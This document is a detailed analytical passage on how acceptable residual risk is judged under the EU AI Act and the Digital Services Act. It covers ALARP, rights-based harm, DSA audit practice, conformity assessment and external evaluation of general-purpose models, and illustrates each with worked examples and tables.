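Even a correct total is not enough to decide whether the risk is acceptable, because it does not show how the risk is distributed. Four hundred errors scattered at random over 100,000 applicants give each applicant a 0.4% risk. If all 400 instead fall on the 5,000 applicants who have a disability, their error rate is 8% and everyone else's is zero, but the average is still 0.4%. A provider whose only criterion was an average below 0.5% would accept both outcomes.

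Teichmann argues that systematic discrimination would probably count as an unacceptable residual risk because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination. This argument must hold for a tool that fails one in twelve disabled applicants and no other applicants. Article 9(9) also requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. A provider would need a separate risk limit for each group the tool might disadvantage, and enough test data to check each limit, including those for small groups.

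Errors also do more damage when they repeatedly affect the same people. Suppose the same 100,000 people apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 400 of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the errors are spread across many people, but if they all use the same tool and it makes the same mistakes about the same CVs every time, all ten employers wrongly reject the same 400 people.

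| | Independent errors | Same tool, same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | About 3,900 | 400 |
| People wrongly rejected by all ten employers | Practically none | 400 |

If the errors are independent, almost everyone affected loses only one of ten chances and can try elsewhere. When the employers share a tool, 400 people lose every chance, yet no employer would see anything unusual in its own figures. The tool's provider could see the pattern across its customers and should count it in the overall residual risk. If the employers had bought from ten different providers that all built on one model, no single assessment under Article 9 would reveal the pattern.

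How a provider counts events can also make a risk look small. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act does not specify which event's probability a provider must estimate. Suppose a tool leaks an applicant's health data in 1 of every 10,000 decisions. The risk per decision looks negligible, but over 100,000 decisions the provider should expect ten leaks, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. Small harms can also add up, as when each post on a social network slightly affects a user's mental health. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations, which would at least stop a provider from reporting only the lowest.

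### The platforms' residual ratings

Very large platforms already publish ratings of risk before and after safeguards. Watolla collected these examples from the 2024 reports. On Meta's scale for Facebook and Instagram, tier 5 is the most serious.

| Service | Risk | Inherent rating | Residual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 |
| Facebook | Hate speech | 4 | 2 |
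| Facebook | Intellectual property violations | 2 | 2 |
| Instagram | Child sexual abuse material | 4 | 2 |
| Instagram | Hate speech | 4 | 2 |
| Instagram | Intellectual property violations | 2 | 1 |
| Pinterest | Illegal content as a whole | Medium | Low |

The size of these reductions depends on how much the risk differs between tiers. If each tier represents ten times the risk of the one below, Facebook's safeguards remove 99.9% of the risk from child sexual abuse material. If each tier represents only twice the risk, they remove 87.5%, which leaves 125 times as much risk as in the first case. The unchanged rating for intellectual property on Facebook could mean that the safeguards achieve little, or that the tiers are too wide to show their effect.

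An inherent rating is hard to support fully with evidence. Nobody has observed Facebook without any moderation, and Meta could not responsibly switch off its detection of child abuse images to find out what would happen. A company must therefore partly imagine the risk without safeguards, and the worse it imagines that risk to be, the more effective its safeguards look. Residual risk is easier to measure. A platform can count the illegal items in a random sample of what users see, plant test images to find out how many its systems catch, or compare figures from before and after it introduces a measure. Regulators would learn more from these measurements than from the difference between two tiers.

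Bernard found that no platform fully disclosed its calculations in the 2025 reports, so those reports did not supply this evidence either. Even a well-supported tier 2 would not establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because neither the DSA nor the Commission defines tier 2 as low enough.

### How much reduction is enough

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a judgment about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and lawyers have disagreed about how strict this requirement is since the Act was being drafted. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) compared the Commission's proposal with the changes that the Council and the Parliament wanted. The final Act adopted only some of the Parliament's wording.

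| | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judgment** | Residual risk is "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| **Reduction through design** | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
| **Outsiders' part in reducing risk** | None | Experts and external stakeholders, when relevant | None |
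| **Weighing measures against the system's benefits** | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |

The phrase "as far as possible" came from the EU's law on medical devices. Under that law, manufacturers need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between the device's benefits and its risks. The Commission's AI proposal copied the phrase but not this qualification. In 2010 the Commission had objected to a technical standard that let device manufacturers weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit. The revised standard ruled out economic considerations.

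Companies still considered costs under the strict rule. The organisations that certify medical devices reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to keep cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a standard nobody can literally meet encourages companies to fudge compliance, which is a poor basis for trust.

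One proposed test for whether the remaining risk is acceptable is reasonableness, drawn from the law of negligence. It weighs how likely and how severe a harm is against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent most road deaths, but few people would accept it because it would make driving much less useful. Reasonableness can also be stricter than a rule that providers reduce risk as far as technology allows, because a provider who has done so should still not sell a system that remains too dangerous for the good it does.

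They believe cost should not count equally with risk. As a compromise, they suggest the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test from British safety law, which lets a company skip a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Some regulators require a larger disproportion as the risk grows.

The hiring tool shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose 400 wrong rejections remain, and a second redesign costing €600,000 would halve them. If each wrong rejection costs the applicant €2,000, avoiding 200 of them is worth €400,000.

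| Standard | Must the provider redesign the tool again? |
|---|---|
| "As far as possible", read strictly | Yes, whatever it costs |
| Plain comparison of cost and benefit | No, because the cost exceeds the benefit |
| ALARP, if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit | Yes, up to a cost of €1.2 million |

The factor of three and the €2,000 are both invented, and the €2,000 decides the result under two of the three standards. Courts sometimes put a price on a violated right. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But compensation awarded to one person after a violation is a doubtful guide to how many such violations a company may plan for.

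Teichmann interprets the final Act using the ALARP principle. On this reading, the Act's bans cover intolerable risks, its high-risk rules cover risks that are tolerable once the provider has made them as low as reasonably practicable, and most other AI poses broadly acceptable risk. A provider must be able to explain why any remaining risk is minor or why its safeguards and benefits outweigh it. The acceptable level of risk also falls over time. If researchers find a way to remove a previously unavoidable bias, a provider that leaves it in place can no longer call it acceptable.

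The Act's wording only partly supports this reading. In its favour, Article 9(3) covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, and Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance" between requirements. But the article does not mention gross disproportion, and the legislature left out both the Parliament's "reasonably judged" and its proposal to weigh measures against benefits. A regulator could therefore argue that cost does not justify skipping a technically feasible design change. A provider could reply that the legislature also dropped "as far as possible". (Teichmann's references to Article 9(5) are correct, but several other provisions are cited by outdated numbers. The transparency rules, for example, are now in Article 50, not Article 52.)

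ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is probably the most workable test, since every provider has to stop reducing risk at some point and ALARP at least requires the provider to justify stopping. But until a court or the Commission confirms the test, a provider that relies on it takes a legal risk.

The link to the "state of the art" is weaker than it sounds. Teichmann expects it to push companies to keep improving, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino suspect that in practice "state of the art" means whatever the industry currently does. Their example is Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. If the leading companies all accept more risk, a standard based on common practice becomes looser.

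### Whether rights can be managed like safety

ALARP comes from mines and factories, where the harm is an injury. The title of a 2025 paper on Article 9 by the legal scholar Karen Yeung raises the more basic question of whether companies can "manage" risks to fundamental rights alongside risks to health and safety. A post on the University of Oxford (2025) law faculty's blog calls accepting residual risk "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". A manufacturer can openly accept that its ladders will injure 3 users in a million, but it would be strange for an employer to openly accept discriminating against 3 applicants in a million.

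Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends largely on what counts as harm. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications that posed risks* (MacLaren, Ceross, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) defines harm as an interference with a fundamental right. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management*, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released for comment in May 2026, takes the same approach. Under the draft, an interference is a harm even if it causes no loss. For example, reading someone's private data without consent is a harm even if the person never finds out.

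The usual risk calculation does not work under this definition. Suppose a hiring tool infers from every CV whether the applicant is likely to become pregnant. The probability of interference is 100%, and reducing the tool's error rate would only make the intrusion more accurate. Whether the practice is acceptable depends on whether the employer has a justification for it, not on how many errors the tool makes.

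The draft standard also distinguishes *absolute* rights, which nobody may ever limit, from *qualified* rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. Freedom from torture is an absolute right, and privacy is a qualified one. No violation of an absolute right is acceptable, however rare. An unjustified interference with a qualified right is unlawful even if it is rare, although the number of people affected can influence whether an interference is proportionate.

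Gasiola and colleagues think quantifying risk can still be reconciled with protecting rights. Judges already rank interferences with rights by seriousness when they weigh one right against another, so a provider could rank them too, without assigning a figure to each. Gasiola and colleagues also argue that severity comes first under the Act. It bans police use of live face recognition in public places, with exceptions, because of the effect on people's rights, and the ban does not depend on how often the harm occurs. Probability matters later, for example when a provider argues that its system poses no significant risk and so falls outside the high-risk class.

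Their argument mainly concerns how the Act classifies AI systems, but it also suggests a sensible order for judging residual risk. The provider of the hiring tool would first ask whether any remaining error violates a right in a way that nothing could justify. A tool that rejects disabled applicants because of their disability would fail this test, even if it did so only 400 times in 100,000. If the remaining errors were scattered mistakes about people's work experience, the provider could then weigh their number against the cost of reducing them. This order would keep the provider from using a low overall error rate to excuse unjustifiable violations, but it would not fully answer Yeung's question, since someone still has to decide which violations nothing could justify.

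### Who chooses the criteria

The draft standard requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but specifies no acceptable level of risk. It defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", which leaves the provider to find out what those values are. It describes consultation with affected people as useful for this purpose. If the Commission later cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

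The guidance on the hardest question, how to set criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, is in an annex labelled "informative", so it contains no binding requirements. The standard is also late. The German consultation on it ran until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and publication is planned for 30 March 2027. Providers of systems for the uses in Annex III would then have about eight months to apply it before the rules take effect.

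A standards body probably should not set the acceptable level of risk, even if it wanted to. In a 2000 paper on the precautionary principle, the Commission itself called the judgment of acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility". According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, engineers from industry dominate standards committees and have little experience with human rights. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, note that the EU had never before used such standards, or the CE mark, to certify that a product respects fundamental rights. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, which quotes Yeung among other experts, concerns the committee writing the AI standards.

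Fraser and Bello y Villarino propose involving affected groups and having a public authority, such as the AI Office, publish guidance on what counts as acceptable risk. This seems the best available way to divide the work. A regulator cannot set one error rate for every hiring tool, credit model and exam grader, but it could rule out certain outcomes, such as a large gap in error rates between groups, and let providers justify the rest. Companies appear to need such guidance. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's fundamental rights agency that draws on interviews with developers, sellers and users of AI, describes practical guidance on the Act as much needed.

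Without such guidance, providers can do what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", choosing the method that gives the lowest risk estimate. The crudest way is to collect little data. A provider that tests its tool on 100 applications and finds no wrongful rejections might report a risk of zero. But by a standard statistical rule, finding no errors in 100 independent tests is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, or 3,000 of the 100,000 applicants. If the provider had to use this upper limit in its assessment, it would benefit from testing more, because 10,000 tests with no errors would lower the limit to about 0.03%, or 30 applicants.

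## Independent checks on the self-assessment

In all three regimes, the company judges its own risks first, and it often chooses the method and the risk limit as well. The regimes differ in how much outsiders then check the result. Very large platforms must hire an auditor every year. Most providers of high-risk AI systems will confirm their own compliance without an outside check. Companies that signed the Code of Practice must have outsiders test their most capable models, unless an exception applies.

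| Check | Who carries it out | What they examine | Power over the product | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Platform audit** (DSA, Article 37) | An audit firm that the platform chooses and pays | Compliance with the platform's duties under the DSA | None; the firm reports and recommends | Already |
| **Internal control** (AI Act, Annex VI) | The provider | Its own quality management, documentation and development process | The provider decides for itself | From December 2027 |
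| **Notified body** (AI Act, Annex VII) | An authorised assessor, usually chosen and paid by the provider | Quality management and documentation, with its own tests if needed | Can refuse the certificate needed for sale | From December 2027 |
| **External model evaluation** (Code of Practice) | Evaluators that the provider appoints | The model's abilities and behaviour, for a given systemic risk | None; the provider uses the results in its own decision | Already, for signatories |

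### The yearly platform audit

The audit covers all of a platform's duties under the DSA, from its complaints system to its risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), which fills in the details of Article 37, sets out most of the procedure:

1. The platform checks that an audit firm is independent and competent, and signs an agreement listing the duties to audit.
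2. The platform hands over a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It must also give the auditor access to data, systems, premises and staff.
3. For each duty, the auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. It then sets its criteria and a *materiality threshold*, the size of error that would change the conclusion.
4. The auditor tests the internal controls and analyses the evidence on each duty. Where it has reasonable doubts about compliance, it must run further tests, including tests of algorithms.
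5. The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and gives an overall opinion.
6. Unless the overall opinion is positive, the platform has one month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to explain why it will not.

For systemic risk, the regulation requires the auditor to check the platform's conclusions as well as its procedures. The auditor must judge whether the platform identified the right risks and rated their probability and severity appropriately. It must also judge whether the safeguards are reasonable, proportionate and effective, partly by comparing how the platform dealt with each risk before and after introducing the safeguards.

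### How likely the auditor is to be wrong

*Audit risk* is the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion. Auditors of company accounts traditionally split it into three parts and multiply them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

In auditing, *inherent risk* is the risk that a service breaches a duty because of the nature of the service or of the duty itself. It does not mean the risk of harm before safeguards. *Control risk* is the risk that the platform's internal controls fail to catch the breach, and *detection risk* is the risk that the auditor also misses it.

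Suppose a platform must give reasons to every user whose post it removes. Because the platform removes millions of posts in many languages, the auditor puts the inherent risk of a serious breach at 0.8. The platform's controls would miss half of such breaches, and the auditor's tests would miss one in ten of those the controls miss. The audit risk is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04, a 4% chance that the auditor approves a platform that is breaking the law. The auditor can change only the last factor, the detection risk. If the controls miss 90% of breaches, the auditor must test more to lower the detection risk to about 0.056 and keep the audit risk at 4%.

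The delegated regulation adopts the three parts but not the multiplication. Article 9 requires the auditor to consider all three for every duty before testing starts, and to update the analysis when new evidence changes it. It contains no formula, scale or maximum figure. The only target is a "reasonable level of assurance", defined as high but not absolute. Two auditors could therefore both follow Article 9 and accept very different risks of being wrong.

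Sample sizes give some idea of the risk auditors accepted. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examined the first audit reports of 19 platforms and search engines. The accounting firm EY typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from. If it found an exception, it tested at least 15 more. Two other accounting firms, KPMG and Deloitte, gave less detail. Deloitte referred to mathematical models for choosing sample sizes but did not name them.

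A sample of 25 decisions is small for a platform that makes millions. If 5% of the platform's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 25 has a 28% chance of containing no wrong ones, and the auditor would then have no reason to extend it. Raising the detection risk from 0.1 to 0.28 raises the audit risk in the example from 4% to 11%. A small sample can be enough for an automated step that works the same way every time, such as sending a receipt. It is much weaker evidence about human moderation across the EU's 24 official languages, because 25 decisions are only about one per language.

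Sekwenz and colleagues propose samples designed for each systemic risk, such as posts in each country's language from the weeks before an election. At least two people would classify every post independently, and a team of experts would settle disagreements. This would cost far more than checking 25 items, but it would measure how well moderation works.

A further weakness of the formula is that it works only if the auditor's tests can catch what the controls missed. If the platform misreads a duty and the auditor adopts the same reading, the auditor will miss the breach however large the sample is. Detection risk is then close to 1, and the audit risk is about 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, ten times the original figure.

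### Two rounds of results, and the start of a third

In the first round of audit reports, published in late 2024, auditors were generous about systemic risk. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports and found mostly "positive" and "positive with comments" conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. Only X received negative conclusions, from FTI Consulting. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok withheld their conclusions because the Commission was investigating those platforms.

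The main figures for the second round of audit reports, published in late 2025, come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 services, including some that KPMG itself audits. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion. The pornography site Stripchat received a positive one, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Yet 79% of the conclusions on individual duties were positive, up from 72% a year earlier, and the negative share fell from 11% to 6%.

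Both results can be true because one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Suppose an auditor examines 60 duties, and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion. Only about 2% of platforms would avoid a negative overall opinion. Even if the chance per duty fell to 1%, about 45% of platforms would still receive one. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform complies, because a platform that fails one duty receives the same opinion as one that fails twenty.

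The 79% figure has problems too. KPMG's three shares add up to 100%, so they leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, including many of the most contested ones. The auditors of Stripchat and Wikipedia rated whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each rating to every duty in the article. This may help explain why Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in the first round to the highest share in the second.

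Platforms did much worse on systemic risk than on their duties in general:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Examine how the service's own design affects them (Article 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| All duties | 79% | 15% | 6% | Left out |

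KPMG attributes the many comments to how broad and subjective the two articles are, and says more guidance is needed. It found that platforms had set up general procedures for managing risk but still documented their assessments of new products poorly and often failed to link safeguards to anything measurable.

X's second audit shows how loosely auditors apply the categories. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, BDO, the accounting firm that replaced FTI, covered 75 duties and rated none of them negative. It rated 51 positive, with or without comments. For another 14, which had not come up during the period, it checked only the design of X's procedures. It gave no conclusion on the remaining ten because the Commission was investigating them, and for that reason made its overall opinion negative. Under the delegated regulation, an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion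 is negative. An auditor who cannot reach an opinion must explain why, as the reports on Facebook and Instagram did in the same round. If BDO had given no overall opinion, KPMG would have counted 18 negative opinions instead of 19.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the first reports of the third round on 1 December 2026, while others were still coming out, and there are no overall counts yet. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI, its auditor, rejected this reasoning and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

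According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, this round of audits now also covers the code of conduct on disinformation, for the platforms that signed it, and more detailed rules on researchers' access to data.

### How auditors tested algorithms

Many of the harms in Article 34 depend on recommender systems, which are also the hardest part of a platform to audit. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared how auditors tested algorithms in four first-round audits, EY's of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's of TikTok. The study looked at three narrow duties that should be easier to test than systemic risk.

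| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that the system sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving a method or figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of an investigation |
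| Do not use sensitive data, such as health or religion, to target advertising | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on contracts that made others responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

Only the YouTube test of recommendations examined how the algorithm responded, and it did not measure the size of the effect. The checks on advertising could detect an advertiser who openly selects "people with diabetes", but not an algorithm that finds the same people through the recipes they read.

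Solarova and colleagues also noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their tests reached negative conclusions, while positive conclusions rested on claims with little support. The pattern is weak, since there were only four reports, but it suggests a bad incentive, because an auditor who tests less may find fewer reasons for doubt. The study used only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more than those versions show.

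The proposed remedy is *algorithmic auditing*, which uses simulated users to observe what an algorithm does. To test the rule on minors, an auditor could create 100 accounts with a stated age of 15 and 100 with a stated age of 30. Half the accounts in each group watch running videos and the other half watch a random mix. Suppose running shoes make up 12% of the advertisements shown to the adult runners, 11% of those shown to the teenage runners, and 3% of those shown to everyone else. The platform is then almost certainly using the teenagers' viewing habits to target them, whatever it claims in its documents.

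Such tests have their own weaknesses. Fake accounts do not behave quite like people, and small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change the result. Platforms also change their algorithms often, so a finding may be out of date within weeks. An auditor could reduce this problem by running the test monthly instead of yearly.

Auditors were even more cautious about the wider effects of recommender systems. In its audit of YouTube, EY expressly gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, explaining that algorithms can contain bias and may not always work as intended. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, calls this a white flag. The risk that an algorithm does not work as intended is a good reason to test it, and the delegated regulation requires tests where an auditor has reasonable doubts. Holznagel argues that years of research,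 journalism and whistleblower evidence should have raised such doubts.

### Benchmarks that platforms set for themselves

The DSA leaves many terms open to interpretation. For example, a platform must suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, but the law does not define "frequently". According to Holznagel, Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. EY did not question this figure. Its contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. EY's audit criteria mostly repeated the text of the law.

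Such an audit measures whether Facebook follows its own rules. If a court later decided that three violations are "frequent", the auditors would have approved a breach for every user with three to six violations.

The delegated regulation is partly to blame. It requires auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform, including its benchmarks. Under one recital, if a platform meets its own benchmarks but the auditor doubts them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Holznagel argues that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA, and that the regulation cannot reduce this to compliance with the platform's version of it. He is probably right about the law, since a delegated regulation cannot override the act it supplements, but the auditors' reading of the regulation was plausible.

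Auditors can object that they are not judges, and that five firms might interpret "frequently" in five ways. Holznagel accepts this and considers the variation useful, because competing interpretations help regulators and courts find the right one. The audits have also made public some benchmarks that only the companies knew before.

Official guidelines are a more direct solution. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which a user's own statement of age is no longer enough. They are not binding, but auditors can measure platforms against them. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measure themselves against the guidelines in their 2026 reports. Similar guidelines for each area of systemic risk would make it much harder for a platform to choose an easy benchmark.

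### Paperwork instead of outcomes

Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked procedures on systemic risk, such as whether the platform had a documented process and had matched each risk to a safeguard. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when the platforms must assess critical new functions before launch, but none of them named a launch that should have had an assessment. The delegated regulation requires auditors to determine whether the platform "correctly identified" these functions, which they cannot do by reading a policy.

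Auditors rarely asked whether a safeguard had reduced the harm, although the regulation requires a comparison of the situation before and after each measure, and a platform's own data would often allow one. Other features of the audits are easier to defend. Auditors had no settled benchmarks, and an auditor who guesses at the meaning of "critical" may face legal claims if the European Commission disagrees. They had reason to examine documents, since a platform with no record of how it assessed a risk probably did not assess it well. They also had reason to use different methods on different services. The Commission designed the rules to allow this because illegal goods on a marketplace and illegal posts on a social network call for different tests.

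FTI's first audit of X shows that auditors could do more, even with documents alone. X's policy was to leave some borderline posts online but show them to fewer people, and its assessment described this only as a safeguard. FTI objected that the policy could also increase risk, because the posts stay up, and that X should have examined both effects. FTI also found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks.

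### Auditors chosen and paid by the audited

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about what the law means. It then hired BDO for the second round. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group had advised its members that in many cases they should withhold conclusions on duties the Commission is investigating. BDO did not repeat FTI's criticism, as X could have expected given that advice.

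X may have changed auditors for another reason. AliExpress also changed auditors, and some EU rules on company accounts require companies to rotate audit firms. But the DSA allows a platform to replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one, and the audit firms competing for this work know that.

The DSA does contain safeguards for auditor independence. The auditor may not provide other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit or the year after it. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and investors still find those audits useful. FTI's repeated negative findings on Pornhub show that a paid auditor can stay critical and keep the client.

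The comparison with company accounts is imperfect, however. Accountants apply detailed standards that the client did not write, whereas under the DSA the platform supplies many of the benchmarks. Investors can sue over bad accounts, but users harmed by a poor DSA audit have no obvious claim against the auditor. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as alternatives that have received little attention. The Commission could also assign the auditor and recover the cost from the platform, so that the platform no longer chooses who audits it.

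Auditors have weak reasons for withholding conclusions during an investigation. They argue that the Commission may have evidence they have not seen, and BDO added that it did not know enough about the Commission's reasons to plan its tests. But an auditor can always give an opinion on the evidence it has and explain the limits, as FTI did. Holznagel notes that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and that EY skipped 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook even though it confirmed that Meta had cooperated fully. Investigations can last for years, so withholding conclusions can leave the duties that most worry regulators unaudited for that long.

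### High-risk systems: mostly no outsider

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, through internal control under Annex VI. The provider of a CV-sorting tool would proceed as follows:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and so on.
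3. It verifies that the way it designed the tool, and the way it plans to monitor it after sale, match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the tool in the EU database.

No outsider sees the documentation unless an authority asks for it. If the provider tested its tool on too few applications from disabled people, the same staff may overlook the gap again when they review their own file. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but not every year.

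A notified body matters mainly in the remaining area, biometrics, which includes face recognition. Under Annex VII, it assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, with access to the training and testing data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. It can refuse a certificate, and it periodically audits the providers it certifies. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years. Where the police or the immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority replaces the notified body.

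Providers of AI in regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, so a notified body that already examines a surgical robot will also examine its AI.

A provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, as a platform does its auditor, so this check has the same independence problem. But the notified body has more power, because a provider that needs a certificate cannot legally sell without one, whereas X could ignore FTI's recommendations and keep operating.

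Lawmakers relied on internal control because product certifiers have long experience with physical safety but little with hiring software or exam scoring. The Act's recitals describe the limited role of outside assessors as suitable for an initial phase. The Commission can later extend the notified body procedure to the other areas, depending on how well internal control works and whether there are enough assessors. This plan is reasonable if somebody collects evidence on how often providers wrongly approve their own systems, which authorities could do by testing a few hundred declared systems chosen at random.

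### Standards in place of an assessor

Harmonised standards are supposed to make internal control more reliable by turning general requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into procedures that a provider can follow. A provider that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to comply, so an authority that challenges the provider has to show what is wrong.

Outside experts thus write the standard once instead of examining each system. This is much cheaper than thousands of separate assessments, and it gives small companies a method they could not have developed themselves. But nobody outside the company confirms that it followed the standard correctly. The presumption is also only as strict as the standard. The draft standard on risk management leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider, so two providers could both follow it correctly while one accepts ten times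 as many wrongful rejections as the other.

A provider of a biometric system that fully applies the relevant harmonised standards may choose internal control instead of assessment by a notified body, which is an outside assessor. If the standards do not exist, or the provider applies them only in part, it must use a notified body unless the Commission has issued common specifications that fill the gap. The first of the AI Act's standards appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. If the set is still incomplete in December 2027, makers of face recognition systems may face more outside scrutiny than they would with a full set.

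### Outside tests of general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own staff, and must give them adequate access, information and time. For example, if the risk is that the model helps attackers break into hospital networks, the evaluators might have security experts attack a copy of a network with and without the model.

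The Code lets a provider skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when, for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as a reference model that already meets the Code's conditions. The second is when the provider searched early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no suitable evaluators. In the second case, it must justify the lack of evaluators to the AI Office and take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

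Both exceptions have sensible purposes. A minor update to a safe model does not need a full set of outside tests, and few people can properly assess whether a model helps with biological weapons. But the provider is the first to judge whether its new model is as safe as the old one, and that judgment is one of the most useful things for an outsider to check. A provider could also use the second exception to avoid outside testing, by offering unattractive terms and then reporting that nobody suitable applied.

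After release, the provider must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is as safe as a reference model. The second version matters because refusals of dangerous requests can obscure what a model is able to do. Under the Code, providers may not take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the agreed rules. Without this protection, researchers may fear a lawsuit for publishing a flaw.

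External evaluation comes closer to testing outcomes than most platform audits have, because the evaluators run the model themselves. But it is narrower, because they do not have to assess whether the provider chose the right risks or set a reasonable limit, and they have no vote on the release. Suppose a provider accepts a success rate of at most 5% for attacks on hospitals. Its own tests show 3%, and it adds a margin of 1 percentage point. If outside evaluators reach 6%, the provider will find it hard to justify a release. If it found no evaluators, it has to allow for what they might have discovered, but the Code does not specify by how much. The provider could raise its margin to 2 points, for a total of exactly 5%, and still release the model.

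## What must be disclosed, and to whom

Auditors and outside evaluators see a company's files because the company has hired or invited them. Everyone else depends on what the law requires the company to disclose. Platforms have to publish the most, while AI providers mainly inform their customers and the authorities.

| Audience | DSA: very large platforms | AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Act: high-risk AI systems |
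|---|---|---|---|
| **Users and people affected** | Reasons for removing content; main ranking criteria | No duty to tell users about the risks found | Notice and explanation of certain decisions |
| **Business customers** | No comparable risk information | Documentation for developers | Instructions for deployers |
| **Authorities** | Full risk and audit reports every year; data on request | Documentation on request; under the Code, full safety reports | Documentation on request |
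| **The public** | Redacted reports; moderation figures | Summary of training data; under the Code, some safety summaries | Entry in an EU database, for most Annex III uses |
| **Researchers** | Public data, and internal data after vetting | No legal right; under the Code, model access for some evaluators | No legal right |
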